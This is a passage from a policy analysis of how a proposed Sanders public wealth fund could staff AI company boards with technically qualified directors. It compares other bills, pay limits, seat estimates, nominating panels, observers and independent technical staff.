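Ministers can still force a director out. In October 2015 Norway's trade minister, Monica Mæland, announced that she had lost confidence in Svein Aaser, the chair of the telephone company Telenor, over the information he had given her about a corruption case at a company Telenor partly owned, and he resigned. Because Mæland acted in public, parliament and other shareholders could judge her reasons.

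Norway's oil fund, a separate body that invests abroad, is less involved in the companies it invests in. It may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any of them and does not send its staff to their boards. It publishes its votes five days before a shareholder meeting and explains any vote against the board's advice. The Sanders commission would publish its votes only quarterly, but could easily copy the fund's practice.

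The rest of Norway's approach would be harder to copy. Norway mostly wants Equinor to earn a good return, and a separate agency regulates offshore safety. Sanders wants the directors themselves to protect workers and the public. A nomination committee could find people able to do that, but it would need instructions to look for them.

### Expertise in other American proposals

Representative Chris Deluzio's bill for a manufacturing fund reserves more seats for particular interests than the Sanders bill but sets weaker tests of knowledge. The *Build America Fund Act* (Deluzio, 2026) would have the president appoint 13 governors with the Senate's consent. At least two would represent industry and technology, and at least two academia or science. The others would represent labour, workforce training, regional development, finance and the armed forces. "Representing" an industry doesn't require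 having worked in it as an engineer, so a lobbyist could probably qualify.

The governors would manage the fund, not sit on company boards. The fund could veto actions such as plant closures, patent sales and mass layoffs, which are easier to recognise than an unsafe model. Deluzio would also require companies to give the governors any information the governors considered necessary, a power that would be very useful for an AI fund.

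California's proposed AI safety commission would set a higher standard. Oldham (2026), in *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot measure that its sponsor submitted in December 2025 and amended in January, calls for seven commissioners who would regulate AI companies without owning any part of them. All seven would need expertise in at least one of six fields:

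- AI technology
- AI safety and alignment
- the economics of technological change
- the long-term effects of transformative technologies
- corporate governance
- technology regulation

They would also need a record of serious engagement with transformative AI, but seven lawyers who had written about AI regulation might meet that requirement. The measure makes up for this possible lack of technical expertise with a technical advisory committee, outside evaluators certified by the commission, and permission to pay specialist staff more than the usual state salaries.

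Sanders has proposed a panel of experts in a different bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which he sponsored with Casar. The act would create a cabinet-level agency to enforce a ban on AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. A board of AI experts would give the agency independent scientific and technical advice. The sponsors' summary sets no criteria for choosing the experts, and the agency could ignore their advice. The wealth fund's commission would not have even this kind of board, though that bill's drafters could add one with a single sentence.

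### Pay and employment bans

Commissioners under the Sanders bill would earn the daily equivalent of level IV of the federal Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior officials. For full-time work, that is about $197,000 a year in 2026. The bill caps staff pay at level V, about $185,000, and temporary experts' pay at the daily equivalent of that rate. Deluzio's governors would earn more, with roughly $253,000 for the chair and $228,000 for the others.

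AI companies pay far more than public bodies do. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, nearly eight times a commissioner's full salary. At the extreme, the New York Times reported that Meta had offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. Public bodies cannot compete on pay, but they can attract researchers who care about the work, as Britain's AI Security Institute has, or who have already made enough money elsewhere.

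People in the second group would face another obstacle. Commissioners, their spouses and their dependants could not hold shares in a covered company, and staff at private companies like OpenAI often can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale. Commissioners also could not have worked for a covered company in the two years before their appointment, and could not join one for five years after leaving. A researcher who became a commissioner at 40 and served one full term could not return to such a company until 50, though universities, government and smaller start-ups would remain open.

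These bans discourage commissioners from going easy on a future employer, but they make it harder to require recent knowledge. The ECB's guide counts experience as recent if it is no more than two years old. An AI fund that applied both that definition and the bill's two-year ban would exclude nearly everyone whose experience came from a large AI company. It would have to recruit mostly from universities, nonprofits, small companies and government testing centres.

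The bill sets no pay for fund representatives, doesn't ban them from owning shares and doesn't limit their earlier or later jobs. This would make recruitment easier, but an engineer could leave Nvidia and represent the public on its board within days. Deluzio's rule for former governors is a sensible middle course. It would bar them for five years from companies that the fund had invested in and that they had dealt with, but not from the whole industry. A similar ban for representatives should probably also cover the company's direct competitors.

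The fund could afford to pay representatives well. Hiring 160 of them at $300,000 each, a typical fee for a director of a large company, would cost $48 million a year, or about 0.0007 percent of the nearly $7 trillion that Sanders expects the fund to hold. Paying them in cash and making them give up any shares the company awards would remove a personal reason to oppose a costly delay.

### How many representatives the fund would need

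Nobody has published a list of the companies the Sanders bill covers, so any estimate depends on how broadly the Treasury would read the bill. The estimates here assume that each board has nine seats and each director serves on only one board. The fund would get four seats on each board under cumulative voting, or all nine if it won an ordinary election outright.

| Assumed number of companies | Four seats each | Nine seats each | One AI expert each |
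|---|---|---|---|
| 8: the leading model developers | 32 | 72 | 8 |
| 40: also the main chip makers and data centre operators | 160 | 360 | 40 |
| 150: also many makers of servers, network equipment and robots | 600 | 1,350 | 150 |

The threshold of $200 million in annual receipts is low for hardware companies, so the figure in the lowest row is almost certainly too small. If each representative sat on the boards of two companies that don't compete, the fund would need half as many people, but they would have less time for each company.

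Filling 160 seats with experienced AI testers would take more people than the 100 or so technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. Finding 40 qualified directors would be difficult but possible, particularly because a chip maker's board needs a semiconductor engineer more than an expert on language models, and semiconductor engineering is an older and much larger profession. Vetting candidates would be easier than finding them, because 160 seats with five-year terms would produce about 32 appointments a year, a fraction of the number the ECB vets.

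### Paul Christiano's appointment

The US government has employed at least one person who would pass almost any test of technical qualification. Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of their answers, and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he has worked at the Commerce Department's testing centre under two administrations.

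When he joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, the Foundation's announcement described him as still a government adviser and only an observer on the company's board. Some coverage made the appointment look like a simple move from government to company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* said he had "served" as a government adviser and would be a director of both OpenAI and its nonprofit.

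His career shows that a top researcher will sometimes work for the government at government pay, but not how many would, or whether they would accept a board seat from a fund whose commissioners a president might dismiss. The Foundation chose him, so his appointment isn't evidence that a public body would have picked someone as good. OpenAI, Anthropic's Trust and the government have all turned to him, which is a little discouraging because it suggests they are drawing on a small group.

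### One expert, or a minimum for everyone

Reserving one of the fund's seats on each board for an AI expert is the least demanding improvement to the bill. The drafters could require five years of hands-on work in building, testing or securing AI systems, some of it within the past two years, and accept government and university work. Each board would then have at least one public director able to see what was wrong with a safety test. The commission would have less freedom in choosing directors and would need perhaps 40 specialists, who are scarce.

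But a single expert can be wrong, and the other directors may stop thinking about safety because it has become the expert's job. The expert might also specialize in language models when the company's main risk is theft of its chip designs. The board seat is much more useful if the expert also joins the committee that reviews safety and security, since directors outside that committee may never see the detailed results.

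Requiring every representative to meet a minimum standard of technical knowledge would reduce excessive deference. A course of a few weeks could teach a union leader, without making them an engineer, why a model's score depends on its tools, what a test cannot rule out, who can copy a model's weights and how incidents reach the board. Representatives could practise on real system cards and take a refresher every year because the subject changes so quickly. This would help with decisions such as the release of Claude Opus 4.6, where a representative needed only a little knowledge to ask several useful questions.

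If the minimum technical requirement is too high, it will exclude the workers, parents and teachers whom Sanders wants on these boards, but if it is too low, meeting it will reassure people without showing that a director is qualified. The ECB handles this reasonably well for bank directors by letting them fill gaps in their knowledge after appointment and judging the board as a whole, and an AI fund could do the same.

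### Nominating panels and observers

An outside nominating panel would guard against patronage. Scientific academies, engineering societies, unions and consumer groups could each name members, and the commission would have to choose representatives from the panel's list. Even a president who dismissed the commissioners could replace an unwelcome expert only with someone else the panel considered competent. The panel would also be separate from the fund's owner, and the same separation between owner and judge of competence makes the ECB's test credible.

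The panel could also be captured by AI companies, because many of the people best able to judge AI expertise have worked for them, own their shares or depend on them for research money. Panel members would need disclosure rules of their own, and rejected candidates would need a way to appeal, as the Irish case shows. The process might add several months to each appointment. That delay would be tolerable for a planned vacancy but a problem if a representative resigned during a crisis.

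A board observer is the lightest option, and a government could negotiate one without owning any shares. The observer could be a working scientist from the testing centre, and would not normally owe the company a fiduciary duty, so would avoid the conflict that a civil servant would face as a director. This would give the government earlier information but no more power, because the board can wait out an observer's objections and can usually ask observers to leave when it discusses legal advice. Zico Kolter is an observer at OpenAI, but his influence there comes from the committee he chairs. A government observer would need a similar source of influence, such as the right to have an objection answered in writing before a release.

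### Independent technical staff

Technical staff would be the most useful support for representatives, because even an excellent expert would join a board with no colleagues, no computers and no access to the model. A team working for the fund could read the full test results behind a board summary, rerun the important tests and tell representatives what management had left out. The Post Office's directors had plenty of advice, but it came through managers and the company's own lawyers.

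The Sanders bill would allow the commission to hire such a team outside the civil service rules and to borrow federal employees. It doesn't require a team or give the team access to anything. Delaware law lets directors inspect a company's books and records for purposes related to their position. That should cover existing test reports, but it probably wouldn't let a director's staff run new tests on an unreleased model. Extending Deluzio's information clause to cover models and computer systems would allow such tests.

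Five specialists for each of the eight leading developers would cost about $7.4 million a year in salaries at the bill's cap, and computing time could easily cost more. The fund could pay for both, though it might have to raise the cap to hire good people. A harder problem is that one team could not safely work on unreleased models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company would worry about its secrets leaking to the other, and advice that led both to delay might break the bill's ban on coordinating competitors. Separate teams would reduce these risks, but then nobody would be able to compare the companies, and that ability is one of the main advantages a public owner of the whole industry could have.
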